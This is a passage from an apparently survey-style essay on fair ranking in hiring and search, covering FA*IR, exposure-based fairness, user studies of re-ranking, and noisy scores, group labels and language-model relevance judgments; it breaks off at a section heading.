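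The first row also shows that merging groups can hide the exclusion of one of them. Ranking by score alone put nobody under 25 in the top 500. With the two age groups merged and the shares of the data as the target, the original FA*IR lost only 0.0011 of NDCG, but its list still had nobody under 25. The new version lost over 30 times as much NDCG because it included people under 25.

### When each group passes but a combination is missing

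Separate targets for gender and race can leave out people who belong to both protected groups. Suppose an employer wants half of a shortlist of ten to be women and half to be black, and the list contains:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Black | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The totals for gender and race both match their targets exactly, but the list contains no black women. If white women and black men alternate down the list, it even stays within LinkedIn's floors and ceilings for both gender and race at every prefix.

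LinkedIn's method and the 2022 version of FA*IR can avoid this by treating every combination of attributes as its own group. With a target of 25% for black women, LinkedIn's floor requires at least one in the top 4 places, and FA*IR's one-group test requires at least one in the top 9.

But combinations of groups are often small, and both rules guarantee small groups a place only far down the list. If black women make up 8% of a pool, the floor does not require one until place 13, and the one-group test does not until place 28. On a shortlist of ten, neither rule would guarantee them a place. Dividing people into finer groups will not fix this on its own, but an employer could raise the target above their share of the pool or add up results over many searches.

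### What algorithms can and cannot solve

People can also belong to overlapping groups with separate bounds, such as women, black candidates and black women. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) studies this case with a method that searches for new weights in the scoring formula instead of re-ranking, so that the same formula applies to everyone. One reason is the legal risk of treating groups differently after scoring, as in *Ricci*. In Cai's example, a college gives school grades and SAT scores equal weight, and its top 500 includes 150 women and 30 black applicants, short of its targets of at least 200 and 50. Weights of 0.54 and 0.46 might meet both targets, or the college might have to move further from equal weights.

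Ties can make it hard even to check whether a given formula meets the bounds. If many applicants are tied at the cut-off, the college can choose among them, and some choices may meet the bounds while others don't. Cai proves that deciding whether a suitable choice exists is NP-hard when the number of groups is unlimited, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. The proof uses an extreme example in which everyone is tied and each group needs at least one member. The college then has to find a few people who together represent every group, which is a well-known hard problem.

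With a small, fixed number of groups and a short list, the check takes time proportional to the number of candidates. Tied applicants who belong to exactly the same groups are interchangeable, so the program only has to calculate how many to take from each combination of groups. Three overlapping groups make at most eight combinations. The hardness result is therefore not a practical obstacle for most employers.

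Ando and Yokoi (2026), in *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints*, study how to re-rank a list to find the permitted list closest to the original. They measure distance by the number of pairs of candidates whose order changes. For a wide class of rules about prefixes, they prove that a simple greedy method finds the closest list exactly and in reasonable time. The class includes bounds on non-overlapping groups at regular intervals, provided the groups' shares are whole numbers of candidates at those points. For the four groups with 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%, this happens every 20 places. The class also includes some rules for groups nested inside larger ones, but separate bounds on women and black candidates do not fit this pattern, because the two groups overlap and neither contains the other.

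A fair list may also have to combine several rankings, for example one from each member of a hiring committee. Ando and Yokoi prove that finding the fair list with the smallest total distance to these rankings is NP-hard even when there are only two, although two rankings are easy to combine without fairness bounds.

Part of the problem becomes easier when distance is the total number of places candidates move, rather than the number of reversed pairs. *Fairness in Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure and gives the first exact polynomial-time method for finding the best fair top-k list. For a ranking of all candidates, its method guarantees a total distance of at most twice the minimum, compared with three times for earlier methods. In the paper's experiments, the results were usually close to the best possible.

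Their fairness bounds apply only to the top k as a whole. A committee that used the method to choose ten people could meet its target for women and still rank them all at the bottom of the ten. This may not matter much if the committee interviews all ten. But if it works down the list and stops at the first good candidate, it would also need bounds on the list's shorter prefixes.

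## From places in the list to attention and to selection

FA*IR and LinkedIn's method both guarantee a group a number of places in the list. But a group with its share of the places can get less than its share of the attention, and even a group that gets the attention may not get the jobs.

### Exposure

Researchers can rarely observe attention directly, so they estimate it from position. A candidate's exposure is the attention she can expect from her place in the list. Most papers use the same discount as NDCG:

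exposure of place j = 1/log₂(1 + j)

First place is worth 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. A group's exposure is the sum of the values of the places its members hold.

In the ten-place example, FA*IR puts protected applicants in places 4, 7 and 9, which have a combined exposure of 0.431 + 0.333 + 0.301 = 1.065. The total exposure of all ten places is 4.544, so the group has 30% of the places but only about 23% of the exposure. Strict alternation, which LinkedIn's method produces, gives the group 50% of the places and about 45% of the exposure. Its share of exposure is below half because the non-protected applicant comes first in every pair.

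If the three protected applicants took the top three places instead, they would have 47% of the exposure, and the list would still pass FA*IR's test. Three guaranteed places can therefore give them between 23% and 47% of the exposure. The algorithm produces the lowest share because it places each forced candidate as late as the test permits.

### Equal exposure, or exposure in proportion to merit

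In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018), Singh and Joachims proposed dividing up exposure directly instead of counting places. In their main example, six people apply for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, and the three women have 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant.

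Sorting by score puts the men in the top three places. Their average exposure is 0.71, against 0.39 for the women. The women are about 4% less relevant on average but get 45% less exposure. (The paper reports 30% less, but its formula gives 45%.) FA*IR at p = 0.5 would accept a list that starts with three men if a woman comes fourth, so it does little to reduce this kind of gap.

Singh and Joachims offer several rules. The simplest gives both groups the same average exposure. Another makes average exposure proportional to average relevance, which would give the men 51% of the total exposure and the women 49%.

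No single order of these six people satisfies either rule. First place gets so much exposure that whichever group holds it receives at least 53% of the total, even if its other two members come last. The solution is to show different employers different orders. If the platform tosses a coin for each employer to choose between man, woman, man, woman, man, woman and the reverse, both groups get equal exposure on average, and DCG falls by only 0.4%.

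For longer lists and other rules, the method works as follows:

1. It sets up a table of probabilities, one for each applicant in each place. Every row and every column has to add up to 1.
2. A linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, finds the probabilities with the highest expected DCG that satisfy the fairness rule.
3. A known theorem turns the table into a lottery over ordinary rankings. For N applicants it needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 of them, which is 26 for six applicants.
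4. The platform draws one ranking for each employer. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the employer's identity, so that the same search always shows that employer the same list.

This accounts for the way a tiny difference in score can become a large difference in attention, which counting ignores. But the guarantee holds only on average. In the coin-toss example, every employer sees a list in which one group has 57% of the exposure. That may be fine when hundreds of employers run the same search. A firm filling one post sees only one list, and for that firm FA*IR's weaker guarantee has the advantage that it holds for every list.

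The two rules also treat merit differently. Equal exposure ignores relevance, so Zehlike and colleagues associate it with the "we are all equal" worldview. The resulting loss in DCG depends on how far that worldview is true. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same coin toss would still equalise exposure, but DCG would fall by about 21%. The proportional rule avoids this by allotting exposure in proportion to the relevance scores, so any bias in the scores carries over into the exposure.

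The proportional rule can also be impossible to satisfy. With such low scores, the women should receive about 2% of the exposure, but the logarithmic formula gives them 36% even if they are ranked in the last three of six places.

A third rule requires each group's click rate to be proportional to its relevance. Singh and Joachims calculate the chance of a click as exposure multiplied by relevance. If the members of each group are about equally relevant, this rule is nearly the same as equal exposure. It also assumes that employers who look at a candidate judge her on relevance alone, whatever her gender.

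### Keeping accounts over many searches

All these rules apply to groups, so one woman could get most of the women's exposure. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) defines fairness for individuals. It adds up each person's attention A and relevance R over a series of rankings. The series is fair if the ratio A/R is the same for everyone.

Suppose three freelancers appear in three searches, with relevance scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 each time. The logarithmic formula gives the three places 47%, 30% and 23% of the attention. If the order never changes, the first freelancer collects 1.41 units of attention and deserves 1.02, while the third collects 0.70 and deserves 0.99. Biega and colleagues measure unfairness as the sum of these differences across all freelancers, which is 0.78 here. If each freelancer holds each place once, everybody collects 1 unit and the sum falls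 to 0.04.

A real platform doesn't know which searches will come next, so the method re-orders each list as it arrives. It brings the running totals as close together as it can while keeping NDCG at or above a minimum the platform chooses. If that minimum is 1, the method can only swap people with equal scores.

Running totals would also catch the ranker that passes FA*IR's test every time by always stopping at the minimum.

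The method assumes that the platform's own relevance scores can stand in for what people deserve. Biega and colleagues accept that this is unsafe if the platform suspects a bias it cannot correct, and suggest aiming instead for equal attention for everyone in that case. The method also assumes that attention in one search makes up for a lack of it in another. This is reasonable for a ride-hailing driver, who gets many similar jobs, but less so for a job seeker who wants one particular post.

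Later work has kept the simple model of attention. For instance, *What's in a Query* (2025), a paper on fairness across sequences of searches, still treats attention as depending only on position.

### How the answer depends on the reader

Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether a list is fair without knowing how people read it. They object to the logarithmic formula because, on a list of 100 results, it gives the last eight places together more attention than the first. It also has no adjustable setting, so it gives the same attention curve for someone looking for a film trailer and someone hiring an engineer. They prefer a curve on which each place gets a fixed fraction of the attention of the place above, with the fraction depending on the website and the task.

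The choice of curve makes a large difference to the ten-place lists. If a recruiter reads all ten profiles with equal care, a group's exposure is simply its share of the places. The other columns show its exposure under the logarithmic formula and on a steep curve where attention halves at every place:

| Order (N non-protected, P protected) | Equal attention | Logarithmic | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
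| N N N N N N N N P P | 20% | 13% | 0.3% |
| N N N P N N P N P N (FA*IR) | 30% | 23% | 7% |
| N P N P N P N P N P (alternating) | 50% | 45% | 33% |
| P P P N N N N N N N | 30% | 47% | 88% |

If the protected group should get half of the attention, the last list gives it too little when the reader looks at every profile equally, nearly the right amount under the logarithmic formula, and far too much when the reader rarely gets past the second profile.

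Sapiezynski and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. On a dating site, white users held first place in 54% of the lists but made up 48% of the profiles shown. Black users were overrepresented in the next few places. The lists therefore tend to disadvantage Black users if people look at only a few profiles, but more often favour them if people look at 30% to 45%. Google's results for "medicare reform" leaned towards one party or the other depending on how far down the page the reader was likely to go.

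Their own test checks whether any plausible curve would make a list fair. They applied it to 412 lists of at least 100 candidates from a résumé search engine. About 92% passed when the allowed deviation was one standard error, and all passed at two. An auditor who lets the curve vary will therefore pass nearly every list, but one who fixes it without evidence may wrongly pass or fail a list.

The solution is to measure how people read. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, viewed an average of 106 CVs per job and clicked on 24, so the halving curve would be badly wrong for them.

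### How often the measures disagree

Measures of fairness involve many choices, so it is not surprising that they give different answers. In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) applied a range of these measures to four sets of results. One set came from four book recommenders, with female authors as the protected group. The others came from 5, 14 and 23 systems that searched for academic papers, with groups based on the economic development of the authors' countries. FA*IR's test gives a yes or no, so Raj and Ekstrand turned it into a score by averaging its binomial probability over all prefixes.

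They then compared how the measures ranked the systems by fairness. The measures showed no clear consensus, and those that agreed on one set of results often disagreed on another. The most consistent pair, both based on exposure, agreed to some extent on all four sets and fairly strongly on three. The comparison used correlations, so it doesn't give a rate of disagreement. Two of the correlations cover only four or five systems, so they could easily have come out differently by chance.

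Some of the disagreement is legitimate because the measures assess different things. Some compare a group's exposure with its share of the population, and others compare it with the group's relevance. FA*IR's score does not fall when the protected group has too many places, but most of the other measures also count that as unfair.

Measures of group fairness in rankings have flaws. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, checked eleven measures against thirteen desirable properties, and most had only a few of them. The measures that Yang and Stoyanovich proposed in 2016 do not show which group is worse off. The ratio of two groups' average exposure has no upper limit, so for a list with one woman at the top, it can keep rising as the platform adds men below her.

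Measures with a narrower purpose agree more closely. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), nearly all the measures of fairness alone ranked the same system first for each dataset. That system almost never had the most relevant results, and measures that combined fairness and relevance in one number differed on which system was best. A platform is better off reporting the two separately than relying on a combined score to settle the trade-off.

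### What people choose from a balanced list

None of these measures involves an actual choice. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether the gender mix of a list affects whom people pick. Over 4,900 people recruited online each saw eight invented candidates for one of 14 jobs and ranked the four they would recommend to a friend. A quarter, half or three quarters of the candidates were women. The researchers assigned names and pronouns to the profiles at random and shuffled the order, so that neither qualifications nor position could explain a preference for one gender.

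If people ignore gender, the number of women among their four choices should follow the same distribution as a random draw of four from the eight candidates. With balanced lists, this roughly held for 10 of the 14 jobs, where women received between 47% and 54% of the choices. Only 3.5% of plumbers in the US were women, yet participants who saw four female and four male plumbers chose women and men equally often.

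For the other four jobs, the choices differed from a random draw. Women received 60% of the choices for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 58% for nannies, but 47% for urologists and 45% for dermatologists. Sixteen out of 100 people chose four female gynaecologists, whereas one or two would have done so by chance. For gynaecologists and nannies, no mix of candidates removed the preference for women, which came mainly from female participants.

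The result for the ten jobs is encouraging but less precise than it looks. Each mix had about 100 participants per job, so a test on the top choice alone would miss a real 60–40 preference nearly half the time. The candidates were also equally qualified by design, which is the easiest case for a balanced list. In practice, an employer can show four female plumbers out of eight only if at least four are available.

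### What people choose after re-ranking

Peng and colleagues varied the number of women and randomized their positions. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, kept the number fixed and varied the positions, which is closer to what a re-ranking algorithm does to people already on the page.

They took three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the lower half. A total of 1,079 online participants played the employer. Each chose four people, in order of preference, for three jobs: helping with a move, staffing an event and doing someone's shopping. Some saw TaskRabbit's order, some a random order, and some an order from LinkedIn's DetGreedy with a target of 42% women, which put the women in places 2, 4 and 6. By the logarithmic formula,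 this raised the women's exposure from about 21% to 31%. (Other participants saw the same lists with the genders swapped.)

The table shows the percentage of women among the people chosen, averaged over the three jobs. Each cell gives the result for TaskRabbit's order, then the random order, then DetGreedy.

| List | Women compared with men | First choice | All four choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far fewer completed tasks | 5 / 13 / 14 | 18 / 22 / 22 |
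| 2 | As good or better | 36 / 47 / 56 | 46 / 47 / 47 |
| 3 | Similar, nearly all beginners | 5 / 9 / 14 | 18 / 20 / 24 |
| All | | 16 / 23 / 28 | 27 / 30 / 31 |

Re-ranking clearly changed who came first. Its effect on the four choices together was much smaller, about one more woman among every 25 people chosen. Re-ranking might therefore change the decision of an employer who hires one person, but an employer who interviews four would usually see much the same people.

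The effect also depended on the candidates. Measured over four choices, it was largest in the third list, where the women were much like the men but TaskRabbit had ranked them last. In the second list, participants were already choosing women for nearly half of their four picks, although only three in ten candidates were women, so there was little room for an increase. In about 12% of a sample of written explanations, participants said they were balancing the genders themselves.

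A random order produced more than half of the overall gain, so much of the benefit came from removing the disadvantage of TaskRabbit's order. A platform could have done that without setting a target for women.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that re-ranking works less well where employers have a persistent preference, as they did for men in the moving job. Their figures only partly support this. Women's share of all four choices rose by 5 percentage points for moving, more than for either of the other jobs. But their share for moving was the lowest before re-ranking and remained the lowest afterwards, at 28.5% compared with about 33% for the other two jobs.

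The effect may well be different in real hiring. The researchers told participants that the ranking took account of full résumés, which participants could not see. Participants therefore had good reason to treat a high place as evidence of quality, and might have given it less weight if they had known that an algorithm had moved some people up to meet a target. On the other hand, all ten candidates fitted on one page, and position could matter more on a site where recruiters have to click through several.

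These results are evidence about LinkedIn's strict floors, but only weak evidence about FA*IR. With the same target of 42% and an unadjusted α of 0.1, FA*IR would leave the first list as it was. In the other two, it would put the women in places 5, 8 and 10, where they would get about 22% of the exposure, hardly more than before. If attention drives selection, FA*IR would have changed very few choices here.

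### Evidence from real recruitment

Having more women on a list does not always lead to more women being chosen, even when the people choosing write the list themselves. *A longer shortlist increases the consideration of female candidates in male-dominant domains* reports ten studies with 5,741 people, in which participants who extended their shortlist for a male-dominated role added a larger share of women than they had first named. In one experiment that included the final decision, described in Scientific American's *The Longer Short List Effect*, 2,166 people with experience of the technology industry listed either three or six candidates to run a start-up. The ratio of women to men rose from about 1:5 on the short lists to 1:4 on the long ones, but 17% of the people with long lists chose a woman, which was not significantly more than with short lists.

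Who draws up the list can matter more. Sarabi and Lehmann, in *Who Shortlists?*, studied a multinational company that moved shortlisting from hiring managers to its human resources departments. The change came at different times in different parts of the company, which allowed a comparison, and it increased the share of women among new employees. Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2025), describing what appears to be the same case, reports that the company was not particularly aiming to hire more women. Busy managers had relied on colleagues' recommendations and on assumptions about who would fit. The study is valuable because it covers real hires, but it did not test a minimum share, and the new shortlists may have differed in many ways besides their gender mix.

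Recruiters can also correct a list themselves. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex between 2023 and 2025. For each one, an algorithm recommended candidates, and the recruiter could look at them or go straight to a manual search. The system hid names, photos and gender. The candidates recruiters picked by hand were more balanced by gender than the algorithm's recommendations, and recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more people ended up with the most balanced set. Since recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, the vacancies where they did may have differed from the others from the start. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired.

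Human judgement does not always have this effect. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose equally across racial groups when working alone, but followed the preferences of a racially biased AI system up to 90% of the time. Information about individuals can instead reduce disparities. In a field experiment by Avery and co-authors, evaluators rated women lower than men when they did not see the applicants' scores from an AI assessment. Showing them the scores closed the gap without a target for any group.

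Platforms still seldom measure whether more exposure leads to more selections. LinkedIn's test of DetGreedy did not, and neither did a four-week experiment described in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026), in which a job-matching platform gave more exposure to users who seemed likely to leave. The researchers measured whether these users stayed, but did not separately establish whether they had received more effective exposure, more approaches from recruiters or more matches.

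## What it means for relevance to be known

FA*IR requires a score for every candidate, but it can be used without knowing who is really qualified. Zehlike and colleagues allow the scores to come from a machine learning model that may itself be biased. To build the list, the algorithm only checks which scores are higher, so squaring all the scores in the ten-place example would not change the list. It would change the losses, because these are differences between scores.

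The claims made for the method therefore depend on different assumptions:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Every prefix has enough protected candidates | The group labels are right (the scores don't matter) |
| The list contains the best people from each group | The scores put the members of each group in the right order |
| No other list that passes the test has smaller losses | The scores also put members of different groups in the right order |
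| The losses are small | Gaps between scores also match gaps in real qualification |

The last three claims hold if the scores are true and complete. But scores can be biased against a group, noisy or missing, and real scores may have all three faults.

### A loss that may not be real

In the ten-place example, FA*IR puts protected applicants with scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 in places 4, 7 and 9. It reports an ordering loss of 0.10 and a selection loss of 0.06. Suppose the score understates every protected applicant by the same amount. The list and the reported losses stay the same, but the real losses do not:

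| Understatement | Real ordering loss | Real selection loss | Who bears the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Non-protected applicants |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Non-protected applicants |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Protected applicants |

If the scores understate the three applicants' merit by 0.10, the applicants deserve 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and FA*IR's list is in perfect order of merit. The order by score then has the real losses, because it places someone who deserves 0.90 below someone with 0.82 and leaves out someone who deserves 0.86. If the understatement is 0.20, FA*IR's correction is too small.

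As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the result depends on the size of the bias, which nobody can determine from the scores alone. Zehlike and colleagues argue that their fairness condition at least limits the effect of a biased score. It does limit the effect on how many protected candidates get places, but not on which ones get them.

### When scores are noisy

A score can be fair to both groups on average and still be wrong about individuals. FA*IR allows for chance in the mix of groups but treats the scores as exact. Zehlike and colleagues left the effect of noisy scores to future work. Suppose every score in the example has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and nobody knows anything else about the applicants. Then the applicant who scored 0.76 and got an interview has a 20% chance of being better than the applicant who scored 0.82 and didn't.

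Singh, Kempe and Joachims, in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021), argue that uncertainty about merit calls for a randomised order. They start from the principle that nobody should do better than someone with more merit. They restate this principle using probabilities, because grades and test scores are only evidence of merit. If A is at least as good as B with probability ρ or more, a fair ranker should treat A at least as well as B with probability ρ or more.

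Suppose two applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8, and the evidence gives the first a 60% chance of being better. Sorting by grades always ranks her higher, while a fair ranker would do so 60% of the time.

To rank a whole list, the method draws each candidate's merit at random from its probability distribution given the evidence, then sorts the candidates by the drawn values. Each candidate gets each place with exactly the probability that she deserves it, given the evidence. If this reduces the rankings' usefulness too much, an employer can guarantee only a fraction φ of these probabilities. For example, if a candidate has a 50% chance of belonging in the top ten, φ = 0.8 guarantees her at least a 40% chance of being there. A linear program finds the most useful set of rankings for any φ.

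In the researchers' tests on film ratings, full randomisation lowered NDCG by less than one percentage point, and by at most two under the most extreme settings. They also built a system that recommended papers to participants at KDD 2020, a data-mining conference, and gave the randomised order to a random half of those who signed up. The randomised order roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest band of exposure. The 461 people who used the system looked at nearly 11 pages of recommendations each, whichever order they got. No difference in behaviour between the two groups was statistically significant, but users with the randomised order read 28% fewer abstracts on average, so the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss for users.

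Like Singh and Joachims's lottery over rankings, this approach is easier to defend when the same candidates compete many times than when an employer fills a single job. An outsider also cannot check whether that employer chose at random. Singh and colleagues reply that ranking a candidate with a 3.91 above one with a 3.90 is also close to random, but easier to defend. That reply holds for near ties, though the employer would still have to explain the draw to the candidate who lost.

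Randomising does not correct bias either. If an employer's estimates understate women's merit, random draws from those estimates will too. Singh and colleagues accept this and want the correction made in the estimates, where others can examine it. For example, an admissions officer who thinks that private tutoring inflates rich applicants' scores should state what merit a given score implies at each level of wealth, instead of deducting points by an ad hoc rule.

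Noise can harm a group even when the scores are unbiased. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) makes this point about minorities on whom a model has little data. Suppose two groups have ten applicants each, and half of each group is qualified. The model can tell majority applicants apart fairly well, so it gives five of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other five 10%. It cannot tell minority applicants apart, so it gives all ten 50%.

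The top eight by score are the five majority applicants with a 90% chance of being qualified and three from the minority. A qualified majority applicant therefore has a 90% chance of selection, while a qualified minority applicant has only a 30% chance. The paper proposes a rule that evens out these chances. Here it would select about three people from the majority and five from the minority, lowering the expected number of qualified people among the eight from 6 to 5.2. FA*IR with p = 0.5 would select the same eight people as ranking by score, because three minority applicants are enough to pass its test.

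### Missing scores and scores inferred from clicks

FA*IR cannot place a candidate who has no score. If a platform leaves her out of the pool, her exclusion will not appear in the losses, which compare only people with scores. If a model predicts a score for her, the list is complete, but the new number may be biased or noisy. Online platforms usually make such predictions, with clicks as their evidence. (They have far more gaps to fill when every user gets a personal list.)

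Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, set out five conditions that relevance scores should meet before anyone uses them as a measure of what people deserve:

- **Credibility:** items of greater true worth get higher scores on average.
- **Consistency:** the scores settle down as the data grow.
- **Stability:** training the model again with different random settings gives much the same scores.
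- **Comparability:** the ratios between scores match the ratios between true worth, both for individuals and for groups.
- **Availability:** every item has an unbiased score.

Comparability matters most for rules that share out exposure in proportion to relevance. FA*IR can build its list from the right order alone.

The researchers tested the conditions on three datasets of 50,000 items. They generated true relevance for one from a normal distribution and for another from a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are far more relevant than the rest. The third consisted of Wikipedia articles, half of which they counted as relevant to one query. Simulated users looked only at the top ten results, paid more attention to higher places, and clicked more often on relevant items. A model then learned relevance from the clicks, giving extra weight to clicks in places that users rarely look at.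 The researchers ran this process for 500 rounds and repeated it ten times.

| Condition | Normal | Pareto | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Met | Met | Met |
| Consistency | Met | Met | Met |
| Stability | Met | Met | Met |
| Comparability of individuals (rank correlation with true relevance, 0.3 needed) | Failed, 0.09 | Failed, 0.23 | Failed, 0.27 |
| Comparability of group averages | Met | Met | Met |
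| Availability | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The failures on availability are less serious. The model gave every item a score, but the test also required the scores to have the same distribution as the true labels. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that continuous scores can hardly match labels with only two or five grades.

The low correlations are more worrying, and they also cast doubt on the credibility result. The scores passed that test because their median rose with each grade of true relevance, although the scores of different grades overlapped considerably. The paper mentions rank correlation as another way to measure credibility, with a possible threshold of 0.5, which none of the three datasets would have met.

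Group averages were much more accurate because individual errors tend to cancel. The ratio that measures unfairness in group exposure was 3.42 with true relevance and 3.41 with inferred relevance on the normal data, and 2.18 and 2.21 on the Pareto data. This is fairly reassuring for rules about groups. However, the simulated groups had equal average relevance and the users had no prejudice against either, so the experiment shows the effect of noise in the scores but not of bias.

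### When group membership is a guess

FA*IR also needs each candidate's group label, which many employers do not record. Some US lenders and health insurers that lack such labels infer race from surnames and addresses.

A single wrong label can break the guarantee. Suppose that, in the ten-place example, the records list the non-protected applicant with 0.86 as protected. He then has the highest score in the protected queue, so he takes the place that the table reserves at number 4. The first two real members of the group come seventh and ninth, and the third, with 0.76, loses her interview to the applicant with 0.82. The list passes the test only because of the wrong label. If a group has lower scores, people wrongly assigned to it will tend to be near the front of its queue, so wrong labels can be more common among those who benefit than in the pool as a whole.

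Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson studied this problem with five real tools in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021). Three infer race or ethnicity from names, one infers gender from names, and one infers both from a photograph. The tools tended to classify members of minorities as white, and the photograph tool tended to classify women as men.

The researchers used LinkedIn's DetConstSort to re-rank 3,251 chess players by rating, 3,308 start-up founders by funds raised, and 1,115 equestrian athletes by competition ranking. They compared the results with re-ranking based on better labels: self-reported gender, and race as judged from photographs by a majority of three online workers.

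| List | Examples of wrong labels | Effect of re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chess players | One tool labelled 15 white and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white | Hispanic men were more underrepresented than before |
| Founders | All five people labelled as Hispanic men were white or Asian | Hispanic men remained underrepresented |
| Equestrian athletes | Some white women were labelled as Asian men | These women rose sharply, while Asian men mostly remained underrepresented |

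For the chess players, re-ranking with inferred labels produced a much less fair list than re-ranking with the better labels, and with one tool the list was less fair than it was without re-ranking. NDCG stayed about the same whether or not the list became fairer.

One remedy, proposed in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022), is to replace the labels with probabilities. A candidate with a 70% chance of being a woman adds 0.7 to the expected number of women, and the method limits the expected number from each group in every prefix. It allows some slack, mostly near the top. No method can eliminate this slack entirely, because if every candidate is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the first two will have the same gender half the time, whatever the order.

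In one simulation, 40% of the people labelled as minority and 10% of those labelled as majority were mislabelled. On a scale where 1 is the fairest, ranking without a fairness rule scored 0.75. Three existing fair-ranking methods scored 0.68 or less when their targets were strict, while the new method scored 0.81 and kept at least 98% of the utility.

The same researchers also used the chess data, this time aiming for equal numbers from four combinations of race and gender. Names predicted these groups poorly: of the players given a more than 75% chance of being a non-white man based on their names, only 31% were labelled as one. Even so, the existing methods were fairer than no rule, scoring about 0.61, and the new method scored 0.67. Flawed labels can therefore be better than none, depending on the errors, the target and the measure of fairness.

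Ghosh and colleagues object that probabilistic methods, like lotteries over rankings, are fair only on average. They also doubt that anyone can reliably bound the error rates. The alternative is to ask people directly, with careful thought about the categories. If people are reluctant to answer, the researchers say, designers should seriously consider whether to rank them by algorithm at all.

An auditor has an easier task because she needs only a group's overall share, not everyone's label. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) estimates such shares from a labelled sample. The auditor draws places in the ranking at random, with a higher chance for those near the top, and pays someone to identify the group of each person drawn. Each labelled person then counts as 1 divided by her chance of being in the sample, so a woman with a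 10% chance counts as ten women. The estimate from any one sample may be wrong, but the average over all possible samples is correct.

The researchers tried this on simulated results from 800 search systems, with labels for 10% of the items. The fairness estimates had a typical error of about 0.03. Ranking the systems by estimated fairness gave an order that had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.84 with the true one. Dropping the unlabelled items instead gave a correlation of less than 0.6 on most measures. Sampling more heavily near the top of the list improved the estimates of exposure, but a plain random sample did about as well for group shares.

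This would suit a platform that wants to check thousands of lists for a persistent shortage. It is little use for a single top ten, where a 10% sample is one person, and it cannot supply the individual labels that FA*IR needs for re-ranking. Kırnap and colleagues also assumed that the relevance labels were complete.

### Relevance judged by language models

Language models can cheaply label any number of items whose relevance is unknown. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises comparisons of these labels with those of human assessors. Both kinds of label rank whole search systems in much the same order, but their agreement is weaker on individual topics. This matters for FA*IR because errors that cancel out over hundreds of searches still affect the applicants in a single search.

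*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that several open-weight models rate passages too highly, especially on graded scales. If a model inflated every candidate's score by the same amount, FA*IR's list would not change. But the study also found that a passage's length and its overlap with the query's wording influenced the ratings. If this holds for CVs, applicants could gain by repeating phrases from the job advertisement.

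The errors also depend on the subject. According to *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), disagreements with human assessors are concentrated in certain kinds of query, such as requests for definitions and questions about policy. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of Brazilian legal texts, the models' labels were good enough to compare search systems by NDCG, but not by the share of relevant documents in the top ten. In *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), Saha, Mitra and Dutta asked models to judge documents and highlight the relevant passages, and concluded that models can save human assessors a lot of work but cannot replace them.

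*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) cites researchers who see no fundamental difference between a language model's relevance label and a ranker's score, since both are predictions of relevance. A platform that fills in missing scores with a language model's labels therefore still doesn't know the candidates' true relevance. If it uses the same model to rank candidates and to judge the ranking, it may also overestimate how good the ranking is.

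Audits of hiring suggest that these scores can favour some groups, and not always the ones an employer would expect. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on paired résumés with names that signalled race or gender, using 24,024 paired postings per model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Every model with complete gender data released in 2024 or later either favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points or showed no gap. The racial gap also changed direction between generations of models.

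Other results are less uniform. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large experiment in which several models gave higher scores to female names but lower scores to the names of black men, and a study of Indian interview transcripts that found no significant effect of gender, caste or region. In another audit it describes, ties and candidate order had effects about as large as the demographic ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in job descriptions.

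An employer who protects women because an older model undervalued them may switch to a model that overvalues them. FA*IR would then often change nothing, because the ranking by score would already pass its test. But if the employer had set p high to make up for the old bias, the rule could still push men down the list, and the men's real losses would be larger than the ones FA*IR reports.

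## Why the method does not carry over directly to recommender systems

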